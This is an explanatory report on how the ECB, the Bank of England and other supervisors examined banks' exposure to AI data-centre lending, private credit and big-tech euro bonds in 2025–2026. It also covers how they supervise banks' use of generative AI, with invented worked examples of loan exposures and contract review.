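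Questions from a supervisor can still make a bank more careful, but the effect would be hard to separate from other causes. Euro area banks had already tightened their standards for business loans in general in the last quarter of 2025. In the ECB's *The euro area bank lending survey*, the share of banks that tightened exceeded the share that eased by 7 percentage points. The banks' main reasons were the economic outlook and a lower tolerance for risk.

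### A bad month for shares

Bloomberg's article appeared in a month when investors had sold shares in wealth managers, insurers and software companies because they feared that AI would take over part of those companies' business. Shares in money managers with exposure to private credit had also fallen in the week before the article.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that AI companies had also come under selling pressure before the conflict in the Middle East, as they needed more debt and investors doubted that the returns would justify the spending. Investors had also become more negative about private credit, partly because its funds had lent to software and service companies that AI might disrupt.

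Bloomberg reported that the project pre-dated the fall in money managers' shares, so it did not begin as a reaction to the fall. The shorter version in the Taipei Times leaves this detail out. The ECB had announced the workshops three months earlier, and in the same month its *Financial Stability Review* had pointed to the growing role of bonds and private markets in AI investment. Bloomberg did not say when the loan questions began, and "the project" could mean the workshops, the loan questions or both.

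The sell-off and the loan questions were also largely about different risks. Software shares fell because investors thought AI might become good enough to put some software companies out of business. A data centre loan is at risk if demand for AI computing is too weak to cover the rent. A private credit fund that lends to both software companies and data centres could lose money in either case.

### Mapping a bank's links to one data centre

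One banker told Bloomberg that their firm was mapping its exposures to AI firms. The banker called this complex because the firm had to consider loans to AI firms and data centres as well as other links, such as those to electricity suppliers. Bloomberg did not say whether the ECB had asked the firm to do this.

The difficulty is easier to see with a single data centre. Suppose, with invented figures, that a special purpose vehicle owns a data centre worth €1 billion. Investors have put in €350 million, a group of banks has lent €450 million, and a private credit fund has lent €200 million. The debt is then 65% of the value. That is in line with Asia-Pacific practice, where banks usually lend 60% to 70% of a data centre's value, according to the research firm CreditSights, cited by TechNode Global. One of the banks in the group has these links to the site:

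| Link | What the bank has provided | Amount | Where repayment comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Share of the group's loan | €100 million | Rent from the tenant |
| Tenant, a cloud company | General credit line | €150 million | The company's whole business |
| Builder | Guarantee that the work will be finished | €20 million | The builder, if the bank has to pay out |
| Chip supplier | Loan | €40 million | Sales to many customers |
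| Electricity supplier | Loan for a power plant | €60 million | Bills paid by all its customers |
| Fund investor | Loan to the private credit fund | €50 million | Repayments on all the fund's loans |

The amounts add up to €420 million, but a search of the bank's records for data centre loans would probably find only the €100 million lent to the owner. It could miss even that if the bank has filed the vehicle under real estate. The ECB's own estimate of AI lending in November 2026 also left out data centres registered as real estate businesses and lending through special purpose vehicles.

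The tenant matters most to the data centre owner's loan because its rent repays the debt, so a bank cannot judge the loan properly without knowing who the tenant is. CreditSights found that banks in Asia and the Pacific typically want customer contracts of at least seven to ten years, far longer than the initial four-year lease Meta signed for its Louisiana campus.

The bank is exposed to the builder for a shorter time, because the guarantee usually ends once the site is complete. If the builder fails halfway through, the bank may have to pay out on the guarantee while its collateral is an unfinished building.

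Chips make up around half the cost of an AI data centre, according to the Bank of England, so the chip supplier might receive about €500 million for this one. If the owner pays on delivery, the supplier then depends on future orders from other customers rather than on this site. But if the supplier has helped to finance the owner, as in some of the circular deals that have worried economists, it still depends on this site.

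A data centre and its electricity supplier depend on each other. If the data centre closes, the supplier loses a large customer. If the grid connection comes late, the data centre cannot operate, and its owner may have no rent to repay its loan. Such delays can put loans at risk even when demand for AI is strong.

No clear line separates AI lending from other lending. *All chips in!*, by Bank of England staff, counts makers of cooling, storage and networking equipment among the companies whose expected earnings depend on AI. One of its charts groups Uber and Tesla with companies that provide AI applications. It also cites an estimate that each megawatt of AI data centre capacity needs 20 to 40 tonnes of copper, but few banks would call a loan to a copper mine AI lending. Two banks with identical loans could therefore report very different totals, depending on which borrowers they counted.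 One reasonable approach is to count only companies that could not repay their debts if AI spending fell sharply, although that requires a judgement about every borrower.

#### Counting the same money twice

If the tenant has guaranteed the owner's €100 million loan, the bank might list that amount twice, once under the owner and once under the tenant as guarantor, although it can lose only €100 million in total. The tenant's own €150 million credit line depends on the same company, but it is separate lending, so the bank could lose that €150 million as well.

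The loan to the electricity supplier could cause a larger error. If the supplier serves five data centres and the bank includes the €60 million loan in its map of each one, the loan will add €300 million to the total. The bank can avoid this by counting each borrower once and estimating how much of the borrower's income comes from data centres.

Supervisors can make further errors when they add up figures from several banks. Suppose the bank committed €250 million to the owner and then sold €150 million of it to a second bank. If the first bank reports the amount it signed for and the second reports what it bought, the €150 million is counted twice. The bank's €50 million loan to the fund can also be counted twice, because the owner's full €650 million of debt already includes the €200 million from the fund. A supervisor who starts from that total should not add the bank's loan to the fund.

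#### What the map leaves out

A search for data centre loans would also miss the loan to the fund. Eleven days before Bloomberg's article, the ECB (2026) and the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, published a joint report on links between banks and non-bank financial firms. They warned that lending to non-banks that borrow heavily could spread risk through the system, and that gaps in the data limited their analysis.

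Banks can also hold securities backed by data centre loans or data centre property. A bank that holds them does not deal directly with the data centre's owner and may list them with its other securities. Bank of America put the amount of these securities outstanding at just under $50 billion in 2025, according to BeBeez's *UK’s Bank of England to probe data center lending* (2025).

In other cases, the records overstate the risk. In a significant risk transfer, a bank keeps a group of loans on its books but pays investors to absorb part of any losses. Morgan Stanley held preliminary talks with investors about such a deal for loans to businesses involved in AI infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg article in The Edge Singapore. After such a transfer, the bank in the example would still show a €100 million loan but could lose less than that. If the investors had borrowed from another bank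 to take part, some of the risk would have moved to that bank, whose records might show only a loan to a fund.

Ties between the companies are even harder to record. Nikolas Speer, head of banking supervision at the German regulator BaFin, warned in December 2025 of "an increasing clustering" of AI model operators, cloud providers, chipmakers and data centres. He pointed to shareholdings, purchases of computing power and other contracts among them, according to *German watchdog warns banks of AI industry concentration risks* (Comfort, 2025). For example, a chipmaker might own part of an AI company that rents computers from the tenant. The table would then list the chip supplier and the tenant as separate risks, although one event could damage both. If the bank also runs its own systems on the tenant's cloud, the tenant's failure could interrupt the bank's services as well as cost it money.

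#### How much the bank could lose

Even with a perfect list, the bank would not know how much it stood to lose, because that depends on what goes wrong. Suppose the tenant leaves when its lease ends, nobody replaces it and the site sells for €400 million. If all lenders rank equally, they recover about 62% of the €650 million they are owed, and the bank loses roughly €38 million on its loan to the owner. The fund loses about €77 million, but its own investors absorb that loss first. The credit line to the tenant is safe because the tenant is still in business.

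If the tenant leaves because it has gone bankrupt, the bank loses the same €38 million and much of the credit line. If the tenant had drawn the full €150 million and the bank recovers 40% of it, the total loss is about €128 million. More than two-thirds of that loss comes from the credit line, which the bank may never have thought of as data centre lending.

In a slump across the whole AI industry, all six links could suffer at once, and the site would probably sell for less than €400 million. A bank would therefore learn more by adding up its losses under each of several events than by calculating a single figure for its AI exposure. To do this, it would need details of tenants and leases that only its borrowers might have.

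### What other supervisors were asking

The Bank of England had reportedly begun a similar exercise four months before the news about the ECB. Gerace (2025) wrote in *BOE paying closer attention to AI company stock prices* on 8 October that the Bank was looking more closely at UK banks' exposure to AI companies. On 24 October, Bloomberg's *Data Center Lending Probed by BOE Amid AI Bubble Fears* (2025) described a review of lending to data centres. One person told Bloomberg that the Bank had grown concerned as AI spending moved from hiring staff to building data centres, which have few other uses. Lending was still small because investors' own money had paid for much of the early construction.

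This account also relied on unnamed people, and the Bank of England declined to comment on the review. But on the same day the Bank published *All chips in!*, which warned about banks' direct and indirect exposure to AI companies.

The Bank of England's public requests to banks were broader. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2025), published on 2 December, called on lenders and investors to understand their exposures clearly, including under stress. The committee was responding to the failure of two US companies, the car parts supplier First Brands and the car lender Tricolor, but it also warned about the growth of AI debt. It supported a planned exercise, not focused on AI, to explore how private markets would behave in a crisis.

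On 15 January 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, wrote to the heads of international banks operating in the UK. In the letter, *International Banks Supervision*, Jackson and Scott (2026) said that many firms struggled to build a complete picture of their risks across businesses because of data problems. The passage was mainly about dealings with non-bank financial firms, and the letter did not mention data centre loans, but a bank with this weakness would also have trouble completing the map above. Jackson and Scott also expected banks to test their plans for the failure of an important supplier, and to do their own testing where possible instead of relying only on the supplier's assurances. The ECB and other authorities were asking similar questions about cloud providers.

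In April, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was analysing how AI investment was changing the financial system and running simulations focused on whether AI systems might produce herd behaviour.

When Dutch and German supervisors spoke publicly about AI in December 2025, they mainly discussed banks as customers of technology companies. In Bloomberg's *AI Raises Big Tech's Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns* (2025), Steven Maijoor of the Dutch central bank said that more use of AI would increase reliance on companies outside Europe. Speer's warning three days later also addressed banks as users of AI. Neither official was reported to have asked banks for figures on data centre loans.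 According to Mondaq's *BaFin publishes its 2026 risks in focus*, BaFin's list of risks for 2026 included both reliance on a few technology providers and losses that could reach banks through private debt.

By 13 April 2026, Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) was checking major financial institutions' exposure to private credit, according to Regulation Asia's *Financial Services Agency*. On 31 July the FSA (2026) reported that major banks and other institutions had improved their risk management to some extent but still needed better data for their business with overseas funds. The FSA planned to monitor how well they understood the assets those funds held. A bank that knew what a fund held could identify the data centre loans in it, but would still have to search separately for its own loans to data centre owners and tenants.

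## March to November 2026: losses that could reach banks through private credit and bonds

In May 2026, ECB staff published an estimate of how much euro area banks had lent to private credit funds and simulated what a crisis in private credit could cost. In August, they examined the bonds that American technology companies were selling in euros. Insurers, pension funds and investment funds hold much of both kinds of debt, so losses from a failed AI project would usually reach those investors before they reached a bank.

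### How a failed project can hurt a bank that never lent to it

The fund in the earlier example has €400 million from investors and €200 million from a bank, and lends all of it to data centre developers. The bank starts to lose money only when the fund has lost two-thirds of what it lent.

The fund in this example borrows about as much as real ones do. *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), in the ECB's May *Financial Stability Review*, gives average leverage of 40% for euro area funds of this kind and around 30% for American ones.

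A bank that lends to one of the fund's investors has less protection than a bank that lends to the fund itself. Suppose an investor put in €100 million, half of it borrowed from a second bank. Once the fund has lost €200 million, a third of its loans, the investor's stake is worth €50 million, which is what it owes. After any further loss, the second bank depends on the investor's other assets to be repaid in full, while the first bank still has €200 million of investors' money to absorb losses before it loses anything. The companies that borrow from the fund may also have other debts, so the total debt depending on one project can be high even if the fund itself borrows little.

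Banks also promise credit that funds and projects have not yet used. The BIS warned that special purpose vehicles could struggle to refinance their debt, that private credit lenders could become less willing to lend, and that guarantees could be called. These problems can occur together. If a vehicle's debt falls due when private credit funds have stopped lending, the vehicle may draw on its bank credit line to repay them, which moves the risk to the bank.

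A bank and a fund may also have lent to the same company, such as a builder of data centres. If the fund is short of cash and refuses to renew its loan, the company may default on both lenders. The bank then loses money on the company, and any loan it has made to the fund becomes riskier at the same time. The bank's records would list the fund and the company as borrowers in different industries.

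Forced sales can cause losses even when institutions have no borrower in common. A fund that has to pay departing investors cannot quickly sell a private loan, so it may sell bonds or other traded assets. If those sales push prices down, banks, insurers and other funds that hold similar assets lose money too.

Investors had already begun to withdraw from some American business development companies in early 2026, many because of the funds' loans to software companies. These funds lend mainly to small and medium-sized US firms, and the unlisted ones typically let investors take money out every quarter, up to a limit. Some funds paid everyone in full and others applied the limit. A limit reduces the need for forced sales, but investors who cannot get their money out of one fund may withdraw from another.

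Insurers and pension funds accounted for 70% of investments in global private credit funds between January 2017 and May 2026, according to Cera and colleagues. They also buy bonds issued by banks and by banks' corporate customers. If losses led them to buy fewer of these bonds, banks would pay more for funding, and some of those corporate customers would find it harder to refinance.

### The shock in the May 2026 study

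Cera and colleagues simulated a sharp rise in defaults on private credit loans around the world, with the worst losses among software companies. They added the damage in three stages.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies default on private credit | 10% of loans default and lenders lose half of each; for software companies, 30% default and lenders lose 80% |
| 2 | Software companies default on other risky debt | 30% of their leveraged loans and high-yield bonds default, and lenders lose 80% |
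| 3 | Investors sell | Share prices fall by 30% and high-yield bonds lose 25% of their value |

Leveraged loans go to heavily indebted companies, and high-yield bonds are bonds that rating agencies consider relatively risky. The assumptions imply a loss of 5% on ordinary private credit loans (10% × 50%) and 24% on software loans (30% × 80%).

For banks, the study used supervisory figures on 12 euro area banks' lending to private credit funds in 2024. These figures covered private credit worldwide, which matters because euro area investors put about 60% of their private credit money into foreign funds. For insurers and pension funds, the study adapted figures from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU agency.

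| Institutions | Private credit exposure | Share of total assets | Simulated loss after all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | €62.5 billion | 0.2% | At most 1.3% of equity |
| Insurers | €211 billion | 2.3% | About 4% of total assets |
| Pension funds | €52 billion | 1.4% | 5% to 6% of total assets |

The study gives the banks' maximum loss in its text and shows the other losses in a chart. The percentages for insurers and pension funds come from the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The banks' loss is a share of equity, the shareholders' money, so it looks larger than it is beside the others. It would be only about 0.1% of total assets.

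#### Why the direct losses were small

Banks' loans to private credit funds were worth 2.5% of their equity. Even if all those loans had suffered the 24% software loss and the funds' investors had absorbed none of it, the banks would have lost €15 billion, or 0.6% of their equity. More than half of a 1.3% loss would therefore have to come from the banks' other assets. In practice, the funds' investors lose first. Cera and colleagues gave this and the modest amount of lending as main reasons for the small losses.

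The same calculation for insurers gives a direct loss of between €11 billion, if none of their private credit had gone to software companies, and €51 billion, if all of it had. A loss of 4% of their total assets would be roughly €370 billion. Most of the difference comes from the assumed fall in markets, especially in the shares that insurers own. Pension funds also lost most on shares. They held less private credit than insurers relative to their assets, but their total loss was proportionally larger.

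Cera and colleagues thought that insurers and pension funds could generally cope, because they invest for decades and their customers cannot all demand their money at once. With some insurance products, policyholders bear part of the investment loss. The figures for insurers' shareholdings may also be too high, because they can include shares in the insurers' own subsidiaries.

#### How far the results apply to AI lending

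The 30% fall in share prices is an assumption, which Cera and colleagues described as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but severe event. They did not estimate how likely defaults in private credit were to cause such a fall. The study shows how much these institutions would lose in a market crash, but gives little evidence that private credit would cause one. AI companies' shares could also fall because their profits disappointed, without any defaults in private credit, so the third stage may describe an AI slump better than a private credit crisis.

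The defaults in the first two stages are less like those an AI slump would cause, because they fall hardest on software companies, which are more at risk if AI succeeds than if it fails. The study did not simulate separate losses on data centre loans.

The simulation also assumed that the prices of investment-grade bonds, those with good credit ratings, would stay the same. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have some of the highest ratings of any company, so it left out losses on their bonds.

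The estimate of banks' exposure may also be too low. The €62.5 billion includes only drawn amounts, and a fund under pressure is likely to draw more. The study also left out significant risk transfers, in which an investor such as a private credit fund agrees to absorb a bank's losses. If the fund failed, the bank could lose that protection when it needed it.

A bank can also be far more exposed than the average, since a few large banks do most of this lending. Suppose one bank's loans to private credit funds equalled 12.5% of its equity, five times the average. A 24% loss on those loans, with no cushion, would cost it 3% of its equity, which would be a serious loss but far too small to make it fail. On these assumptions, even fairly large errors in the data would not make the direct losses a threat to most banks.

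The estimates for insurers and pension funds depend heavily on the definition of private credit. EIOPA's broader definition, which includes mortgages, gave 5.1% of total assets for insurers and 4.4% for pension funds. After Cera and colleagues removed mortgages and made other adjustments, the shares fell to 2.3% and 1.4%. Estimates of the size of the euro area's private credit industry also vary widely. Funds managed from the euro area had about €100 billion in 2025, while funds legally based in Luxembourg alone had €365 billion at the end of 2022. The Luxembourg figure is larger because managers elsewhere often register their funds there.

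#### Private credit and the mortgage crisis

The American private credit market was worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024. US subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) totalled a similar $1.5 trillion in 2006, shortly before they helped cause a global banking crisis. Private credit was equivalent to 4.7% of US GDP, compared with 10.9% for subprime mortgages, because the economy had grown. Private credit funds also borrow little and mostly have long-term funding, and euro area banks have lent them much less than the banks had at stake in subprime mortgages.

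AI could quickly enlarge the private credit market. Cera and colleagues cited an estimate, similar to Morgan Stanley's, that private credit could supply up to 30% of the roughly $3 trillion needed for data centres. That amount would equal nearly two-thirds of the American private credit market at the end of 2024. They concluded that private credit on its own was currently unlikely to threaten euro area financial stability, but could become a more serious source of losses if exposures grew rapidly and AI brought in less income than expected.

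Existing borrowers also showed signs of weakness. Among euro area companies with private credit, the share whose operating earnings did not cover their interest had risen in recent years. Cera and colleagues found the same trend among companies with leveraged loans and high-yield bonds, but not among those that relied on bank loans. Funds also had about €508 billion that investors had promised but the funds had not yet lent. This can help them keep lending in a downturn, but it also puts pressure on managers to find borrowers, including weaker ones.

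### More banks report on private credit

On 15 June, Noonan and Comfort's Bloomberg article *ECB expands probe on private credit to more banks as fears mount* reported that ECB supervisors were asking more than 20 banks for details of their exposure to private credit, up from about a dozen in earlier exercises. Banks with meaningful ties to the industry would have to report every year. The article relied on unnamed sources, and the ECB declined to comment.

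The May study's figures, which also covered 12 banks, probably came from the earlier group. If so, the next total is likely to be higher because it includes more banks, even if none of them has lent more. To measure growth, the ECB would have to compare the same banks from one year to the next, which annual reporting makes possible.

Sharon Donnery, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, had said the week before that exposures were fairly small compared with banks' other assets but were "growing strongly". She was at least as concerned about whether banks could add them up. A bank needs to know where it lends alongside a private credit fund, and where it has lent to a fund as well as to the fund's investors and the companies the fund has financed. If one bank had made both loans in the two-bank example above, it would have €250 million at stake in the same projects, and the two loans would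 start to lose money at different points.

The lending is also unevenly spread. Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and two British groups, Barclays and HSBC, accounted for almost two-thirds of European banks' disclosed exposure, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. It called the risk manageable because disclosed exposures made up 2.3% of loans.

Noonan and Comfort did not mention any questions about AI. The exercise could still help supervisors find AI lending if banks have to name the companies that the funds finance.

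### Technology companies' bonds in euros

Insurers and pension funds can also hold AI debt as ordinary bonds, and by 2026 they no longer had to buy them in dollars. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had around €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August, according to *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), posted on the ECB's blog on the 31st. A company may borrow in a foreign currency to reach more investors, pay less interest or match its spending in that currency.

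The companies' bonds still made up only slightly over 1% of the main indices of euro corporate bonds. But the companies accounted for almost 10% of new euro bonds from non-financial companies, so their share was set to rise. Amazon's first euro bond sale, in March, raised €14.5 billion, a record for a company in that market, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI*. Metrobank's *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets* reported that Alphabet was already the seventh-largest borrower in one widely used index of euro bonds from non-financial companies.

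#### The effect on other borrowers

Large bond sales could make borrowing more expensive for other borrowers. Duquerroy and colleagues described three ways this might happen. Investors may demand higher yields to absorb so many new bonds, both from the companies selling them and from others with similar ratings. They may also sell other companies' bonds to make room. Index funds have to buy more of a company's bonds as its weight in the index rises, whatever their managers think of the company.

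They found little sign so far that the technology companies' borrowing was making it harder for other companies to borrow. Investors asked for a higher premium on the technology companies' bonds as those companies announced more spending and debt, but premiums on other companies' bonds stayed stable. Demand for the technology companies' new bonds weakened after mid-2026, while demand for euro area companies' bonds held up. Some European companies reportedly timed their bond sales to avoid competing with a large sale by a technology company, which was a minor inconvenience.

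Two members of the European Parliament asked the ECB about the bonds in September. In her reply of 6 November, Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, described the effects on similar corporate bonds as "small and temporary" and saw no significant effect on government borrowing costs. She based this on the August blog post, so the letter confirms the ECB's position but adds no independent evidence. She also expected AI companies, including smaller ones, to issue far more debt in the coming years, which would make the early experience a less reliable guide.

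Both documents mainly address whether the bonds raise costs for other borrowers, not whether bondholders could lose money. Lagarde wrote that euro area exposure to AI-related debt "remains low for now" and that a shock would probably arrive mainly through falling share prices and market contagion. She wrote that it could start with, for example, a cheaper open-source AI model that forced prices down, or shortages of energy, chips or grid connections.

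#### The effect on the people who buy the bonds

Eleven days later, the November *Financial Stability Review* included a box on the risks to investors, *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026). The technology companies issue longer-term bonds than most companies do, so their share of long-term euro bonds has grown especially fast. In its summary of the box, the ECB warns that this leaves long-term investors more exposed to a fall in AI revenue, and that a few companies account for most of the risk.

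The price of a long-term bond is more sensitive to yields. If investors start to demand 5% a year instead of 4%, a 20-year bond that pays 4% falls in price by about 12%, while a five-year bond with the same interest falls by about 4%. A pension fund that holds the 20-year bond to maturity still receives all its money if the company survives, but its accounts may show a loss in the meantime.

Even so, the possible loss on the euro bonds alone is modest. If all €40 billion of them were 20-year bonds, the 12% fall would cost their owners about €5 billion. A 30% fall in share prices would be far more damaging. But euro area investors can also own the same companies' dollar bonds, and the five companies accounted for 15% of the increase in these investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026.

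According to the ECB's summary, early evidence suggested that insurers and pension funds held modestly more of these bonds than the bonds' weight in the market would imply. The summary also found that the bonds made the extra interest on euro corporate debt move more closely with American share prices. Investors who buy European bonds partly to offset the risk of American shares would therefore get less protection. Holdings can also overlap in less visible ways. The Financial Times' *It’s not just SpaceX* pointed out that investors should count Meta's own bonds together with those of its data centre venture with Blue Owl, and that many electricity companies' debt also depends on the technology companies' growth.

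The main danger these bonds pose to banks is indirect. If falling prices led insurers to buy fewer corporate bonds of any kind, weaker companies might be unable to refinance and could default on their bank loans. The ECB wrote in the same Review that banks did not have material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could suffer through their strong links with non-banks.

### Are long-term investors a safer source of money?

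The involvement of insurers and pension funds could spread losses, but Torsten Slok argues in *AI and Financial Stability* (2026), a paper for the ECB's forum in Sintra, Portugal, that it makes the boom safer. Slok is an economist at Apollo Global Management, an investment firm with a large private credit business, so his employer gains if regulators and investors accept the argument.

Slok compares the AI boom with the technology boom of the late 1990s, which he says relied on shares and short-term bank credit. Depositors can withdraw their money from a bank overnight, and the bank may then have to call in loans or sell assets quickly. A pension fund does not have to pay most of its pensions for many years, so it can wait for a data centre to earn back its cost. Slok also cites research finding that insurers steadied bond prices during downturns. If AI disappoints, he expects share prices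 to fall and AI-related debt to come under pressure, but he thinks the correction may be slower and more orderly than in the past.

The ECB's study largely supports him on the danger of a run. Cera and colleagues also considered insurers and pension funds well placed to hold their investments through a fall in prices, and most private credit funds do not let investors leave early. But the American funds that faced withdrawals in early 2026 do allow early exits, and Cera and colleagues expected funds of this type to expand. Long-term investors may also need cash suddenly if they have borrowed or traded derivatives. The ECB warned in its May Review that demands for extra collateral could quickly leave non-banks short of cash.

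The comparison with the 1990s is less convincing, because a boom funded by shares leaves fewer unpaid debts. The AI boom has replaced some short-term bank loans with pension money, which makes it safer, but it has also replaced some shares with debt, which makes it more dangerous for lenders.

Slok's example is a data centre that lasts 20 years, financed by a pension fund that can wait 20 years. The building may last that long, but the computers inside probably will not. Suppose a data centre costs €1 billion, a quarter of it for a building that lasts 20 years and the rest for equipment that lasts six. Its owner borrows €650 million and repays it evenly over 20 years. After six years the owner still owes €455 million, the equipment is worthless, and the building is worth €175 million at cost less depreciation. The lenders are safe only if someone pays for new equipment or has guaranteed the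 debt. The ECB raised the same problem in its November summary, which contrasted investors' long-term obligations with AI assets that lose value fast.

Lenders can avoid much of this by financing only the parts that last, as they did in Meta's Louisiana venture. Slok adds that technology companies guarantee many private data centre deals, which in his view gives lenders the same protection as the companies' bondholders, plus a claim on the property. That is true of a full guarantee, but under a capped one like Meta's in Louisiana, lenders could lose money even while Meta paid its bondholders in full.

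Private credit loans to AI companies also tend to last much less than 20 years, so many borrowers will need new loans before their projects have paid off. A patient investor can wait until a loan is due, but it does not have to lend again.

Slok also argued that public markets deserved at least as much scrutiny as private ones, because so much AI funding comes from them. By his figures, AI-related companies had issued $140 billion of investment-grade bonds so far in 2026, compared with $146 billion from all other companies. His argument serves Apollo's interests, but it is consistent with the ECB's simulation, in which the largest losses came from shares and traded bonds.

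Long-term funding can therefore slow a correction without reducing what the projects lose. Gradual losses give banks time to build up provisions over several years, but they are also easier to miss. Private loans rarely change hands, so funds estimate their value with models, and a bank that has lent to a fund may learn late how much of its cushion against losses has gone.

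## February to December 2026: supervising banks' use of generative AI

On 24 February 2026, the day after Bloomberg reported on the ECB's loan questions, Pedro Machado of the ECB's Supervisory Board explained why supervisors wanted to look more closely at generative AI. Banks often buy it from one of a few large providers, it relies heavily on cloud companies' computers, and users cannot fully inspect the models behind it. Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, contrasted generative AI with many older models. For example, the banks in the 2025 workshops had built most of their credit scoring and fraud models themselves.

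Banks were using generative AI mainly for IT work such as coding and maintenance, for legal and document analysis, and for front-line work such as customer support. AI had therefore moved beyond specialist modelling teams into the daily work of many departments. Machado did not object, saying that supervisors judge how a bank uses a technology rather than the technology itself.

### How the risks arise in contract review

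Suppose a bank's lawyer uploads a loan contract to a generative AI tool and gets back a summary of its main terms, such as whether a guarantee has a cap. The bank may have designed the screen the lawyer sees, but the text goes to a cloud company's computers, where another company's model produces the summary.

Because few companies sell such models, the bank has little bargaining power if its supplier raises the price or withdraws the model. It can switch, but only slowly, since it would have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests for the new model. Many banks may also make the same mistake. If a popular model tends to overlook a certain kind of cap, all the banks that rely on it could overvalue the same kind of guarantee.

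In a letter to Fabio De Masi, a member of the European Parliament, Supervisory Board chair Claudia Buch (2026) wrote that AI risks could become systemic if a widely used tool failed at many firms at once, or if a technology provider became too big to fail. She added that the authorities responsible for system-wide risk did not consider their existing tools the best response to cyber risk. Capital buffers, for example, can absorb a bank's losses but cannot restore a service that has failed.

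Relying on cloud computing matters most when the service stops. Suppose the bank reviews 400 contracts a week, and each takes a lawyer two hours by hand or half an hour with the tool. The tool reduces the work from 800 hours a week to 200, and the bank cuts its team to enough lawyers for 250 hours. If the service fails, they can review only 125 contracts a week. The bank would have coped easily in the tool's first month, before it reduced the team. The bank also has to trust outside companies with confidential information about its borrowers.

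The lawyers cannot see why the model produced a particular summary, so the bank has to judge the tool by testing it. Suppose the tool gets an important term wrong in 1% of contracts, or around 100 in every 10,000. If lawyers check a random sample of 200, there is about a 13% chance that they will find no errors. The bank also has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, and it may have little control over when that happens.

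Machado argued that a bank does not truly control a model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour in terms that are useful for decisions. A strict reading would rule out much generative AI, since he also said that users cannot fully see into the underlying models. A more practical reading would vary the requirement by task. A lawyer can catch an error in a summary by comparing it with the contract, without knowing how the model works. A loan officer has no similar way to check a model's prediction that an applicant will default. But the lawyer's safeguard works only if lawyers keep making the comparison, which takes up some of the time the tool saves.

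Someone also has to be responsible for the mistakes that get through. Machado said that supervisors kept finding banks that split responsibility for AI among IT, data teams, business departments and control functions without a clear framework. In the example, the IT department might have bought the tool, a data team set it up and the lawyers used it. Each could reasonably think that another had tested it. Machado wanted risk managers to assess important uses before launch and senior managers to receive regular reports afterwards.

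### What is public about the workshops

The 2026 workshops were part of the ECB's longer-term work on banks' digital strategies, governance and risk management. Machado's speech suggests that, on strategy and the business model, supervisors would want a bank to say where AI creates value and whether the bank has the staff and skills to use it. On governance, they would want it to name who is accountable and show that risk managers, compliance staff and internal auditors can challenge a decision. On risk management, the bank would need to monitor how well a model works over time and know what to do if the model behaves unexpectedly.

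In her June letter, Buch wrote that supervisors had collected information on banks' AI strategies and uses, and had held dialogues to evaluate their governance and risk management. She did not say whether the dialogues were the generative AI workshops, the 2025 workshops or both. Neither she nor Machado said how many banks took part in the 2026 workshops or what those banks had told supervisors about generative AI. Their statements therefore show what concerned supervisors, but not how common the weaknesses are among banks that use generative AI.

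### What the adoption figures measure

More than 90% of the banks the ECB supervises use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI. Buch gave these figures in a speech in Amsterdam on 22 September, and the ECB repeated them in its overview of 9 November.

A bank counts as a user whether 50 employees are trying out a chatbot or 50,000 depend on one every day, and a small bank counts as much as a very large one. The figures do not show how many banks share a supplier, how many could keep working without it, or whether the tools have made anyone more productive. The broader figure is already above 90%, so it can hardly rise and will not show much about future growth in the use of AI.

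An adoption rate also doesn't show how much banks let AI do by itself. Lagarde said in a speech on 30 September that most current uses in finance involved limited autonomy, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). She added that AI agents, which can pursue a goal with little human direction, were beginning to take on more discretion, for example in trading strategies. If a bank replaced a tool that summarises contracts with an agent that negotiates them, it would take on much more risk, but the 85% adoption rate would not change.

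Banks reported the ECB's earlier adoption figures themselves in a yearly data collection. The yearly figures can show a trend, but a bank may not know about every tool its employees use, and banks may disagree about whether a small trial counts as adoption.

### The benefits banks report

Contract review also shows why banks want these tools. In the example, the tool saves 600 hours of lawyers' time a week. The bank could use that time to review contracts that nobody has looked at for years, which would reduce its risks as well as its costs.

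At an event organised by Eurofi, a forum for financial firms and policymakers, an industry representative called AI a key driver of innovation and performance. Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025) reports that the representative's firm introduced machine learning for fraud detection in 2010 and had expanded it by 2014, after early results showed exceptional accuracy. The firm was now extending its use of AI to generative models, including language models. The account's evidence of success comes from fraud detection, where a firm can later learn which payments were fraudulent. The value of a better summary or a faster answer to a customer is harder to measure.

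Supervisors largely share the banks' hopes for generative AI. In a speech on 3 February, Patrick Montagner, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, called innovation essential and said digital transformation was critical for European banks to remain competitive. He also pointed out that newer firms have an advantage because they have no old computer systems to maintain. A bank that avoids generative AI therefore also takes a risk, because its costs may stay higher than its competitors'.

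Banks and supervisors disagree mostly about whether banks' existing controls are good enough. Many banks told supervisors in the 2025 workshops that they were well equipped because they had decades of experience with complex models. Machado accepted that this experience was an asset but thought that AI required more than expanding existing frameworks. The banks' argument is stronger for credit scoring, where they know the data and can compare predictions with what borrowers did. It is weaker for a general-purpose model from an outside company, because most of their experience is with models they could examine.

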